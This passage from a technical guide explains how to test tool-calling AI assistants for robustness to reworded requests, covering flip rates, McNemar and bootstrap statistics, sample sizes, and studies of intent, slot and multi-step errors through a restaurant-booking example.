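The 11% drop that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor report for Claude 3.5 Haiku is unreliable because it doesn't match the model's scores. The mistake may be in the scores rather than the 11%, since the scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's, including the score in a third condition of the experiment.

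The table probably overstates how much a harmless rewording hurts these models. It shows them failing on roughly one more request in seven, but when Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor looked at the errors, 70–90% were mismatched parameter values, which can still be correct. For example, one request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the paraphrase changed this to "Miami,FL". The models then filled in "Miami, FL" as the location. This was marked wrong because the leaderboard's list of accepted answers contained only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", even though "FL" names the whole state.

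Many of the paraphrases changed names in this way, but the lists of accepted values had only been adequate for the original wording. The scoring was therefore stricter with the paraphrases, which is enough to produce a drop even if the models handle both wordings equally well. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that the scoring caused most of the failures. If correct but unlisted values explain 80% of a 14-point drop, the real drop is under three points, or about six of the 200 requests.

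That estimate is rough because they don't report how many of the mismatched values were correct, and some models may really have filled in the wrong place or date. They suggest scoring by similarity of meaning but leave that for later work. Such scoring could accept wrong values, since "Friday" and "Saturday" are also similar in meaning. It would have been simpler to keep the slot values and change only the carrier phrase, which would have prevented most of the mismatches, and then read the rejected values to see how many of the rest were correct.

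In the third condition, which kept the original requests but added about three similar functions, scores fell by only 1–8%. Sometimes a model succeeded on a request it had failed before, which Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor take as a sign of the models' randomness.

### Wording or chance?

The same randomness can make a base request succeed and its variant fail, or the reverse, even when the wording has no effect. Suppose an assistant has a 92.4% chance of success on every request, however the user words it. The chance that exactly one of two runs succeeds is $2 \times 0.924 \times 0.076$, or 14%, which is the flip rate in the worked example.

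To separate the two causes, the tester has to run every wording several times, including the base request. Repeating only the failed variants would be unfair because they would get a second chance that the base requests didn't.

The repeats make it possible to calculate how much of the flip rate comes from chance. Let $p$ be the base request's chance of success and $q$ the variant's. If the runs are independent, the chance of a flip is

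$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

The fraction is the average flip rate between two runs of the *same* wording, and $(p-q)^2$ is the increase from changing the wording. So if a suite has a flip rate of 6% between runs of the same wording and 14% between different wordings, the change of wording accounts for the other 8 percentage points.

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it reduces chance variation in the results, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time at the normal setting may give it every time at zero, and one that gives it 40% of the time may never give it. The results then no longer describe the assistant that people use.

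A temperature of zero doesn't remove all the variation either. Rabanser and colleagues used it for every model that allowed it, and the outcomes still differed between runs. Causes include rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. The researchers ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five runs of each task and five paraphrases written by GPT-4o. To measure consistency, they took the share of successful runs for each task, doubled it, subtracted 1 and squared the result. They then averaged these scores over all tasks.

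A task's consistency score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The models varied a lot in how sensitive they were to paraphrases, and the latest ones were generally somewhat better. Most models coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a function that returned an error.

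### What changes when an agent repeats a task

A failed run doesn't show which part of the agent's behaviour varies. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and emailing them, and ran each task ten times per model with identical wording, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

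Yagubyan compared the runs of each task in pairs. The score for tool order is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, and n is the length of the longer sequence. The score for arguments is the number of values that two calls share, divided by the number of different values across both calls. The average score was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The wording of the final reply matched in fewer than 5% of the comparisons, so a test that requires a fixed reply will nearly always fail.

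The two scores can mislead on their own. If one run searches for Luigi's before booking and another books without searching, the tool order scores only 0.5, although the record for the Luigi's request allows both sequences. If one run gives the time as "19:00" and another as "7 pm", the arguments score 0.6, the same as if one run booked for four people and the other for two.

Yagubyan also checked whether the runs had done the task correctly, and 77.1% had. The share of correct runs was 90.2% where a model's tool order was most consistent and 61.2% where it was least consistent. Consistency of arguments had no clear link with success, and Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are mostly harmless. That conclusion may hold for search terms and the text of an email, but it doesn't extend to slots such as party size, where any difference matters. The scoring also checked only selected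 arguments, and it matched them against loose patterns.

Vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", had an argument score of 0.52, compared with 0.72 for other requests. This supports making base requests specific, because the effect of wording is hard to see when an assistant's responses to the base request already vary a lot. The study is small, with three or four tasks of each type, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

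### The pass^k measure

Users of a booking assistant need it to work every time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of $k$ runs of a task succeed. If a task succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate is the share of possible selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes, averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

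Suppose the Luigi's request succeeds in four of five runs. There are ten possible sets of three runs, and four of those sets contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Pass@3 would be 100% here, because any three of the runs include a success. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but a diner can't do that with reservations.

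In Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of online shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all of eight runs, was only about 25%. If the model had had a 61% chance of completing each task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have succeeded consistently on some tasks and only sometimes or never on others, which an average success rate can't show.

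In *τ-bench*, a language model plays the customer and words its messages differently each time, so pass^k reflects both wording and chance. If a tester sends identical words each time, pass^k reflects only chance, and the tester can calculate it separately for the base request and each variant.

### Testing whether the drop is real

Back in the worked example, the variants did 8 points worse than the base requests. McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether chance could explain a difference like this between paired results. It ignores the 86 pairs in which both wordings had the same outcome, because they don't favour either wording. If the variants were no harder overall, each of the 14 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often 14 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3:

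$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{14}{0}+\binom{14}{1}+\binom{14}{2}+\binom{14}{3}}{2^{14}} = 2 \times \frac{1+14+91+364}{16{,}384} \approx 0.057$$

The factor of 2 accounts for an equally uneven split in the other direction. A result is conventionally considered statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05, so this one is just short of significant.

However, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend against the exact version because it is too cautious. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in up to 5% of cases, but this one did so in barely more than 3%, even with 100 pairs. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts the observed split at half its probability. It never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 situations they examined. For 11 against 3,

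$$p_{\text{mid}} = 0.057 - \frac{364}{16{,}384} \approx 0.035$$

Software doesn't always follow this advice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free program for comparing models that uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 flips. Two testers with the same 100 pairs could therefore disagree about whether the drop is significant. The tester should choose the version before seeing the results and publish the four counts so that readers can check.

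The test assesses the drop, not the flip rate. If seven requests flip in each direction, the exact version gives $p = 1$, however strongly the wording affects individual requests. The tester needs the repeated runs to find those effects.

Testing many kinds of rewording separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With the thirteen kinds described earlier, and assuming independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 49%. Chandrahas's program can apply Holm's correction, which compares the smallest $p$ with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12 and so on, and stops at the first $p$ that exceeds its threshold.

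### Several variants of one request

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't if the 100 pairs consist of 20 base requests with five variants each. If the assistant can't find Luigi's in the directory, all five pairs fail for the same reason. A single unlucky run of the base request also affects all five comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with the same problem by keeping all paraphrases of a question together in its calculations.

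The paired bootstrap can do this. In its basic form, as Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, defines it, a program repeatedly draws pairs at random from the results and recalculates the difference. For groups of variants, the program draws whole groups:

1. Draw 20 base requests at random from the 20 in the suite, allowing repeats. Each brings all its variants and runs with it.
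2. Calculate the drop for this selection.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the drops. The rest form a 95% confidence interval.

If the 100 pairs in the example do come from 100 different base requests, the interval runs from about 1 to 15 points. The variants are probably harder, but the drop could be trivial or serious. The bootstrap also works with shares, such as four successes in five runs, which McNemar's test can't handle. The tester should average the five runs of each wording first rather than count them as five separate pairs.

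Ignoring the groups can make results look far more certain than they are. Miller calculated the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, for a mathematics test that is similar to a paraphrase test because it presents each of 250 problems in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated the 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 when he grouped the versions of each problem. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

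### How many pairs a test needs

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) identifies three things that determine whether a paired test can detect a difference: the number of pairs, the size of the difference and how often the two results agree. The flip rate is the share on which they disagree. If $f$ is the expected flip rate and $\delta$ the smallest drop worth detecting, Kotawala's formula becomes

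$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(f - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. The formula gives these numbers of pairs:

| Smallest drop to detect | Flip rate 14% | Flip rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 103 | 189 |
| 8 points | 164 | 299 |
| 4 points | 679 | 1,219 |
| 2 points | 2,740 | 4,898 |

Halving the drop to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The worked example had too few pairs, since 100 pairs give only about a 59% chance of detecting the 8-point drop it found. Testers who use an online calculator should check that it is designed for paired results. Kotawala found that three common tools and formulas give about half the required number of pairs when the user applies a popular shortcut to adjust them for pairing.

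Repeating the runs reduces the number of pairs needed, but only up to a point, because repeats average out random variation between runs, not the differences between requests. In one of Miller's examples, running each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The first few repeats bring most of the benefit. In another of his examples, for a single model's score, two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs by half, while no number of runs could reduce it by more than two thirds.

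Groups of variants increase the number of pairs needed. Kotawala multiplies it by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Here $m$ is the number of variants per base request, and $r$ is the correlation between the results of pairs in the same group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. If $r$ is 0.3, a suite of 30 base requests with six variants each has a design effect of 2.5, so its 180 pairs are equivalent to only 72 independent ones. At a flip rate of 14%, that is enough to detect a drop of about 12 points. Sixty base requests with three variants each also make 180 pairs, but these are equivalent to about 112 independent ones. Once each base request has a few variants, writing new base requests usually does more to help a tester detect a smaller drop than adding further variants.

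## What paraphrases reveal about intents and slots

An assistant that does worse on paraphrases may be choosing the wrong intent, or choosing the right intent but losing a detail, and these faults need different fixes. In most research since 2019, rewording the carrier phrase has mainly caused intent errors, while slot errors have come more from adding words around the values or leaving out details.

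### Reworded flight queries

The most careful early study, *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021), tested seven kinds of change common in messages to a working dialogue service at Amazon. For most of them, trained staff rewrote about 200 requests from each of the ATIS and SNIPS test sets. They changed only the carrier phrase and dropped a request if they couldn't find a workable change. Specialists then checked a quarter of each rewritten set, and at least 95% of that sample had to be realistic and show the intended kind of change.

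The model was a BERT classifier and tagger of the kind described at the start, trained on the original data. Sengupta and colleagues compared its scores on the reworded requests with its scores on the same requests before the change. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Change | Example | Intent, ATIS | Intent, SNIPS | Slot F1, ATIS | Slot F1, SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "reserve a flight" for "book a flight" | −19.8 | negligible | −2.8 | negligible |
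| Paraphrase | "can you book me a flight" | −18.6 | −0.2 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| Abbreviation | "2" for "to" | −12.3 | −0.7 | −16.5 | −8.9 |
| Word form | "start booking a flight" | −1.1 at most | −1.1 at most | −1.1 at most | −1.1 at most |

Paraphrasing the ATIS requests raised the model's intent error rate by nearly 20 percentage points. The cause was often a single word. In the ATIS training data, "flight" goes with the intent for finding flights, "fare" with the one for prices and "plane" with the one for aircraft types. When the staff replaced "flights" with "planes", the model switched to the aircraft intent, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

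ATIS makes this shortcut easy to learn. Its carrier phrases contain only 430 distinct words, against 842 in SNIPS, although its requests are longer on average. A model that has seen the same few phrases thousands of times can do well by remembering which word goes with which intent. This fits the finding by Larson and colleagues that banning words also hurt the model badly on ATIS and hardly at all on SNIPS. But vocabulary may not explain the whole difference, because ATIS also has more intents to confuse, and its paraphrases shared fewer words with the originals than the SNIPS paraphrases did.

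Some of the errors may be due to flaws in the test. "Which planes go from Boston to Denver?" could be about flights or aircraft, and the specialists checked whether a change was realistic, which does not guarantee that the intent stayed the same.

Paraphrases caused only small slot losses, presumably because the staff had left the slot values alone, and a value like "Boston" is still recognizable as a city when the words around it change. Abbreviations caused larger losses, perhaps because writing "2" for "to" removes a word the tagger uses to identify destinations. Misspellings hardly affected the intent but cut slot F1 by 8.6 points on ATIS and 5.1 on SNIPS. The misspellings that caused errors included "nite" for "night".

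The most destructive change was putting the SNIPS requests in capitals, which left the wording intact. When Sengupta and colleagues did this, intent accuracy fell to 23.3% and slot F1 to 5.0%. BERT's vocabulary lacks most fully capitalised words, so the model splits "WOULD" into the pieces "W", "O", "U" and "LD". A tester can easily introduce a milder capitalisation problem by accident. The variant "table for four luigi's friday 7" drops the capitals as well as most of the carrier phrase, so if it fails, the next step is to try the same words with the capitals restored.

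### What training on paraphrases repaired

Sengupta and colleagues then added paraphrases to the training data, which they generated automatically by translating sentences into Chinese and back (back-translation). Intent accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.4% on the hand-written ATIS paraphrases and from 76.8% to 91.8% on the synonyms. These results suggest that most of the variants kept their meaning, because the model could hardly have scored so high if many of the expected intents had been wrong.

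Slot F1 fell from 89.8% to 88.8% on the ATIS paraphrases and from 97.0% to 94.3% on the original SNIPS requests, probably because translation sometimes rewords a slot value. The program labelled a value in the new sentence only if it matched the original, so a reworded value went into the training data as if it were part of the carrier phrase.

Adding stray punctuation to the training data also raised intent accuracy on the paraphrases, to 87.5%. Because punctuation adds no new words, part of the benefit may come from making the memorised patterns less reliable, so that the model has to use more of the sentence.

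### When the slots fail instead

Programs can produce far more variants than trained staff can. Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *NATURE*, applied ten automatic changes to the test requests of three datasets. Four of them insert a filler such as "like" or "if you can", five swap a word for a supposed synonym, and one swaps it for a word that sounds similar. They ran two models. The one based on BERT scored as follows on SNIPS:

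| Change | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 | Whole-request accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| Filler before the verb | 98.3% | 92.2% | 79.3% |
| Filler after the verb | 98.0% | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Filler at the start | 97.1% | 86.5% | 54.9% |
| Filler at the end | 97.7% | 72.1% | 13.1% |

Adding a filler such as "if you can" to the end of a request barely affected intent detection but made slot labelling much worse. Averaged over the three datasets, whole-request accuracy fell by about 40 points for both models. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the position of words. Many SNIPS requests end with a slot value, such as the name of a playlist, so a tagger may have learned to label the last few words as part of one, even when they are a filler. Adding or removing a final punctuation mark also sharply reduced whole-request accuracy, to 20.4% on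 SNIPS.

Their endings include "right now" and "right away", though, which can be actual times in a request for the weather or a restaurant, so a tagger could reasonably label them as times. The synonyms are worse, since one makes "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" begin with "play", which is a different action, and another changes "fresh" to "cool", although "fresh" is part of the playlist's name.

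Fourteen volunteers judged 120 of the altered requests. They found the expected intent reasonable for 86–89% of them, compared with about 97.5% of unaltered ones, so the results for synonyms exaggerate the models' weakness. They accepted about 94% of the slot labels, so wrong labels can hardly explain most of the fall in slot scores from 87.9% to 13.1%.

*Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports another large drop. The model, which handled requests about alarms and the weather, had a whole-request accuracy of 87.1% on the ordinary test set but averaged 29.2% on four sets of machine-made rewordings. The researchers had picked rewordings for which the model chose a different intent than it did for the original. People then discarded the meaningless ones and relabelled the rest, since some changes of intent were justified. For example,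 a program may reword "Cancel the alarm" as "Pause the alarm", which the dataset treats as a different action.

The 29.2% comes from a sample skewed toward failures, so it doesn't estimate how often rewording causes an error. The method is good for finding bugs, and it is also a hard test of fixes. The best combination of extra training data and a penalty for treating paraphrases differently raised the average only to 41.3%, and it lowered the score on ordinary requests by 3.5 points.

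### How much wording matters to tool-calling models

A tool-calling model has been trained on far more English than the 430 carrier words of ATIS, so it should be able to interpret "reserve" as "book". But it still has to choose between functions, and most of its errors now occur at that step.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models succeeded on 97.9% of clean tests and on 77.3% of tests in which a program had altered the user's request. Of the failures on altered requests, 89.9% stemmed from choosing the wrong tool.

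In one test request, for example, the user wants directions by metro from a hotel to an exhibition, "not just the time". Another function estimates travel times and takes the same arguments (a starting point, a destination and a means of transport). The slot values fit both functions, so only the carrier phrase indicates which one the user wants. An assistant choosing between `search_restaurants` and `book_table` faces much the same problem.

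The 77.3% is not a measure of paraphrasing alone, because the program altered the requests in four ways:

| Alteration | What changes | A Luigi's version |
|---|---|---|
| Indirectness | The request becomes a paraphrase or hint, or spreads its cues over several sentences | "Four of us would love to eat at Luigi's on Friday at 7." |
| Underspecification | Details become vague or implicit, but it's still possible to work them out | "Ann, Ben, Dana and I need a table at Luigi's on Friday at 7." |
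| Distraction | The request gains background or a second goal | "I might cancel Bella's at some point. Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." |
| Conflict | The request contradicts itself or the user revises it | "Book a table for two at Luigi's on Friday at 7. Actually, make it four." |

Only the first is clearly a variant in the sense used here, and Zheng and colleagues found distraction the hardest of the four. Their score tables combine all four but separate the alterations by strength. Averaged over the seven models, success was 98.8% on the unaltered requests, 95.8% with weak alterations, 86.6% with medium ones and 49.4% with strong ones. A weak alteration might be a minor rephrasing, while a strong one may combine several changes. So most of the loss comes from requests that many people would also have to read twice, and light rewording probably accounts for no more than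 a few points.

Some of the program's verdicts on whether the model succeeded are also open to dispute. Trained annotators reviewed a sample of results from the whole benchmark and agreed with the program in 89.5% of the cases they could judge.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They had GPT-5 mini paraphrase 199 requests from five tool-calling benchmarks without changing names, numbers, dates or places. GPT-5.4 compared 50 of the paraphrases with the originals and found no change of meaning in any. Zhou and colleagues report the results for paraphrases together with those for typos and reworded function descriptions. This group of changes lowered the scores of all 21 models, by between 0.9 and 4.9 points each.

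The margin of error is about seven points either way, so for any single model the loss could be zero or more than ten points. That range is consistent with the rough estimate of under three points left after removing the scoring errors from Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's results. But the paraphrases stayed close to the original wording. One replaces "Find the type of gene mutation" with "Identify the kind of gene mutation", so people's own rewordings would probably cause more errors.

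The functions' names and descriptions mattered far more. When Zhou and colleagues added a similar function and gave the functions misleading names or notes about cost and speed, accuracy fell by roughly 40 points. They also cite users of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building assistants, who found that "summarise the document" went to a search function. Editing the function descriptions fixed the problem.

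### Why advice about arguments didn't help

When an assistant chooses the wrong tool, its arguments are often wrong too, and a developer who sees only the arguments may try to fix the wrong step. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-5.4 mini on 30 altered requests. The model succeeded on 21 requests before they told it to reason step by step about how to fill in the arguments, and on 21 afterward, because the main problem was its choice of tool.

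For comparison, they disguised the functions' names in 30 tasks, then gave the model a readable alias next to each name. With the aliases, the model succeeded at all 30 tasks, up from 21. The comparison is a little unfair, since an alias largely undoes the disguise, and 30 tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit from the advice about arguments. Still, it makes sense to check the function first and to look at the arguments only if the function is right.

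If the assistant chooses the wrong function, that function's description is a good place to start. *JTPRO* (2026), which presents a method for rewriting function descriptions and instructions together, reports that models chose the right tool less often as the list grew from 300 to 1,000 tools, even if they could read very long inputs. In one of its examples, the descriptions of two similar tools didn't make clear when to use each, and adding a short rule for each led the model to the right one. For the restaurant assistant, such a rule could be "Use `book_table` only when the user wants a reservation, not when they ask what is available."

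### Rewording a request that the assistant should refuse

Tests usually reword requests that the assistant should carry out, but *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) also reworded invalid ones. It tested small language models that turn an operator's request into a measurable performance target for a service, using 716 requests with three rewordings of each. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, rewording lowered the share of invalid requests that the models rejected, by up to 18.8 points. Scores on valid requests also fell in most combinations, but by at most 9.4 points.

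Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the losses. Most of the models then lost no more than 2.5 points on valid requests, but they still lost 4.4 to 11.4 points on rejections. A test suite that reworded only the valid requests would have missed most of the remaining losses.

The group for the Luigi's request has this gap because each of its contrast requests has only one wording. An assistant might correctly refuse "Book a table for seven at Luigi's on Friday at 4", because the restaurant is closed then, but accept "Seven of us would love to eat at Luigi's on Friday at 4." At least the contrast requests where a mistake would be serious should have their own variants.

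### Values that the user never gave

*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) measured how often nine language models invented slot values. The models, each small enough to run on one graphics card, had 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research. Each model ran both with and without reasoning (working through the problem in text before answering), which made 18 settings.

Depending on the setting, between 5.5% and 19.7% of the calls contained at least one invented value. Most of these were options or file paths that the user hadn't mentioned. Some may have been harmless, as when a booking assistant fills in "no special requests".

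Inventing a required value is more serious. Tzanis and Klontzas wrote 174 requests that each left out something the tool needed. The worst setting made up the missing value in 62.1% of them, and even the setting with the best overall accuracy did so in 27.6%. Reasoning helped. Across all nine models, the published counts give a rate of 38% with reasoning off and 13% with it on, although one model did worse with more reasoning. Sometimes a model filled the gap with a value from another part of the request. Similarly, an assistant that hears "Book a table at Luigi's on Friday at 7" might book for seven people.

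Tzanis and Klontzas also report that the language models handled at most 5.7% of these requests correctly, but this figure is a poor measure of how well they would serve a user. A response counted as correct only if the model called the right tool and left the missing argument empty. A model that replied "Which folder should I use?" failed, although that reply would be correct under the test records described earlier. The counts of invented values don't have this problem.

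Their own system avoids inventing values by choosing each one from a list of options taken mainly from the request and the tool's definition. None of its 10,888 calls contained an invented value. It did occasionally fill the gap with a value from elsewhere in the request, so restricting the choice doesn't remove the need for a test.

An invariance test can miss an invented value, and so can a test with an expected result if the expected value is common. An assistant that defaults to four will pass every variant of the Luigi's request, including those in which it failed to extract "four". Using a less common number, such as five, in some base requests makes a lucky match less likely.

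### From a failure to the next test

Before looking for a cause, the tester should run both wordings again to rule out chance and read the rejected values to rule out a scoring error. The table below covers single-action requests. It starts with the choice of action because an error there can cause all the others. Each new test changes as little as possible, so that its result supports one explanation over another.

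| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test to write |
|---|---|---|
| "Book" works and "Reserve" fails | The assistant ties the action to one word | Use "reserve" in two other base requests, then write a contrast request with "book" that asks for something else, such as "What time did I book Luigi's for?" |
| The assistant searches when it should book | Two functions have similar descriptions, or the list is too long | Run the same wording with the search function removed, then with both functions and clearer descriptions |
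| Commands work and hints fail | The assistant doesn't infer the action from the situation | Keep the hint and add only "Please book it." |
| The function is right but a detail is missing | The assistant expects the detail in a certain place or after a certain word | Return only that detail to its original position |
| A slot value contains extra words, such as "7 if you can" | The tagger treats the end of the sentence as part of a value | Move the same filler to the start |
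| The reservation has a party size that nobody mentioned | The assistant fills gaps with a guess | Leave out the party size and check that the assistant asks for it |
| The party size is the same as the hour | The assistant took a number from another slot | Change only the hour and see whether the party size changes with it |
| The assistant refuses one wording of an impossible request and accepts another | The refusal depends on familiar phrasing | Write three more variants of the contrast request |
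| Only the version without capitals or punctuation fails | The fault is in how the assistant processes text, not in the wording | Use the original wording and change only the capitals, then only the punctuation |
| Every wording fails in the same way | The function, the starting state or the expected result is wrong | Call the function directly with the expected slot values |

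## Testing requests that take several steps

Many requests need more than one action. If a friend is joining, the Luigi's request might become "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7, then text Ana the time. If Luigi's is full, try Saturday." An assistant can fill every slot of the booking correctly and still fail because it never texts Ana. If it texts her for one wording but not another, a test that checks only the reservation will miss the difference.

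### What the expected result contains

Because of the "if", the right outcome depends on which tables are free, so the tester needs an expected result for each starting state:

| Part | Friday at 7 is free | Friday is full, Saturday at 7 is free |
|---|---|---|
| Required actions | Book Luigi's for 4 on 2026-12-11 at 19:00; text Ana the time | Book Luigi's for 4 on 2026-12-12 at 19:00; text Ana the day and time |
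| Necessary order | Booking, then text | Finding out that Friday is full, then booking, then text |
| Permitted alternatives | Searching first; looking up Ana's number; asking once for confirmation | The same, and trying to book Friday first |
| Forbidden side effects | Booking Saturday as well; texting anyone else; changing the Bella's reservation | Texting Ana about Friday; texting anyone else; changing the Bella's reservation |
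| Final state | One new reservation and one text with the right time | One new reservation and one text with the right day and time |

In the second case, the text has to name the day because Ana may be expecting Friday. In a third starting state, both days are full, and the assistant should explain this to the user without making a reservation or sending a text.

The original record also needs a small change, moving the reservation at Bella's from Saturday to Sunday. The Saturday reservation is at 20:00, an hour after the fallback booking at Luigi's, and a careful assistant might ask about the clash.

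Much of the checking can rely on the final state. In *WorkBench* (2024), a set of office tasks for AI agents, every task has one correct final state across five simulated databases. The agent can reach it by any route and correct its own mistakes, as Styles and Miller (2026) point out in *WorkBench Revisited*. But the final state doesn't show the order of the actions. If Friday is free, an assistant that texts Ana before booking produces the same reservation and text as one that books first. The second starting state, in which Friday is full, exposes the mistake because the assistant texts Ana about Friday before discovering that it can't book.

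Agents can get conditions wrong. In one WorkBench task, the user suspects that a colleague has overdue tasks and wants a meeting with him "if so". The colleague had no overdue tasks, although two were due that day, but the model booked the meeting anyway.

Test writers get conditions wrong too. Some WorkBench requests contained the words "more than" when the answer key was for "less than", so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Styles and Miller corrected this and other faults, and GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% with no change to the model.

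The text to Ana needs its own matching rule. *ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023), a set of test conversations for assistants with tools, accepts a message if a program rates its meaning as close enough to the expected one. As with slot values, that could miss an error, such as "See you at 8" for "See you at 7". It's safer to check the recipient, the day and the time, and to accept any wording for the rest.

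### Counting omitted and unwanted actions

An assistant can leave out something the user asked for or do something the user didn't ask for. Farn and Shin measure the two separately. For omissions they use recall, which works as it does for slot values but counts required calls. For unwanted actions they use another measure:

$$ \text{incorrect-action rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect actions}}{\text{actions taken}}$$

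An action here is a call that changes something, such as sending a message. It is incorrect if it runs without an error but matches none of the required calls. An unnecessary search doesn't count as an incorrect action because it does no harm. A conversation succeeds only if recall is 100% and there are no incorrect actions.

These are some possible results for the Luigi's request when Friday is free, counting only the booking and the text as required:

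| What the assistant does | Required actions done | Incorrect actions |
|---|---|---|
| Books Friday and texts Ana "7 pm" | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Books Friday and sends no text | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Books Friday and texts Ana "8 pm" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Books both days and texts Ana "7 pm" | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Replies "Happy to help!" and stops | 0 of 2 | None taken |

Only the first run passes. A plain success rate counts the other four as equal failures, although a user can fix a missing text more easily than a wrong one. The second run shows a familiar error. Farn and Shin found that when a user wanted to change a calendar and send a message, 2023 models sometimes changed the calendar but did not send the message.

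### Which message to reword

In a conversation, the tester can reword any of the user's messages:

| Message | What comes before it | Base wording | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Nothing | "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7, then text Ana the time." | "Once you've got four of us into Luigi's on Friday at 7, let Ana know the time by text." |
| Answer to a question | "How many people?" | "Four." | "Me, Ana and two others." |
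| Correction | "Shall I book Friday at 7?" | "Make it 8 instead." | "Sorry, I meant 8." |
| Reference | "I can offer 6:30 or 8:15." | "The later one." | "The second one." |

Short replies depend on the messages before them. "The second one" is a variant of "The later one" only because the assistant listed the earlier time first. If it had offered "8:15 or 6:30", the two replies would refer to different tables. "8:15, please" would also get the right table, but it would not test whether the assistant can work out which time the user means.

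Requests with several steps also allow a new kind of rewording, splitting or merging the instructions. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) lists this alongside more familiar kinds. The success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% in a test that mixed reordering, corrections, paraphrases and irrelevant details. The test had only 20 tasks, and because the changes were mixed, we can't tell which of them lowered the success rate.

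Later messages are worth testing separately because assistants do worse on them. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models on conversations that begin with an incomplete request and continue with two follow-ups. Every model succeeded less often on the follow-ups than on the first request. The best agent handled 69.6% of the individual requests but only 39.8% of the complete conversations. If the three outcomes were independent, it would handle about 34% of the conversations, so most of the gap comes from having to succeed three times.

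### Replaying a conversation or letting it run

To test "The later one", the tester has to get the assistant to the point where it has offered two times. One way is to replay a fixed conversation, as ToolTalk does:

1. Reset the databases and rebuild the conversation from the correct tool calls and replies, up to one of the user's messages.
2. Let the assistant make calls and see their results until it writes a reply.
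3. Compare its calls with the expected ones.
4. Discard what it did and continue from the correct version to the user's next message.

A mistake in the first reply therefore can't spoil the test of the second. If the assistant books for two instead of four at the start, the tester can still check whether it understands "The later one". The method also suits paraphrase tests because the base wording and the variant get the same history.

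But replay doesn't show what happens after a mistake. If the assistant wrongly says "I've booked a table for two", a real user will object, and the assistant then has to change the reservation without making a second one. To test that, the tester has to continue the conversation from the assistant's own replies and keep their effects, including any mistaken booking.

A running test can also include tool faults. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built 1,106 tasks in which a tool misbehaves, for example by timing out or returning data in an unexpected format, but at least one route to the right answer remains. The best of 12 models solved 51.3% of them. With hints about how to recover, models completed many of the tasks they had failed, so they were often able to finish but didn't work out how on their own. In the Luigi's test, `book_table` could time out on the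 first attempt. A good assistant would check the reservation list before trying again, in case the first attempt had gone through.

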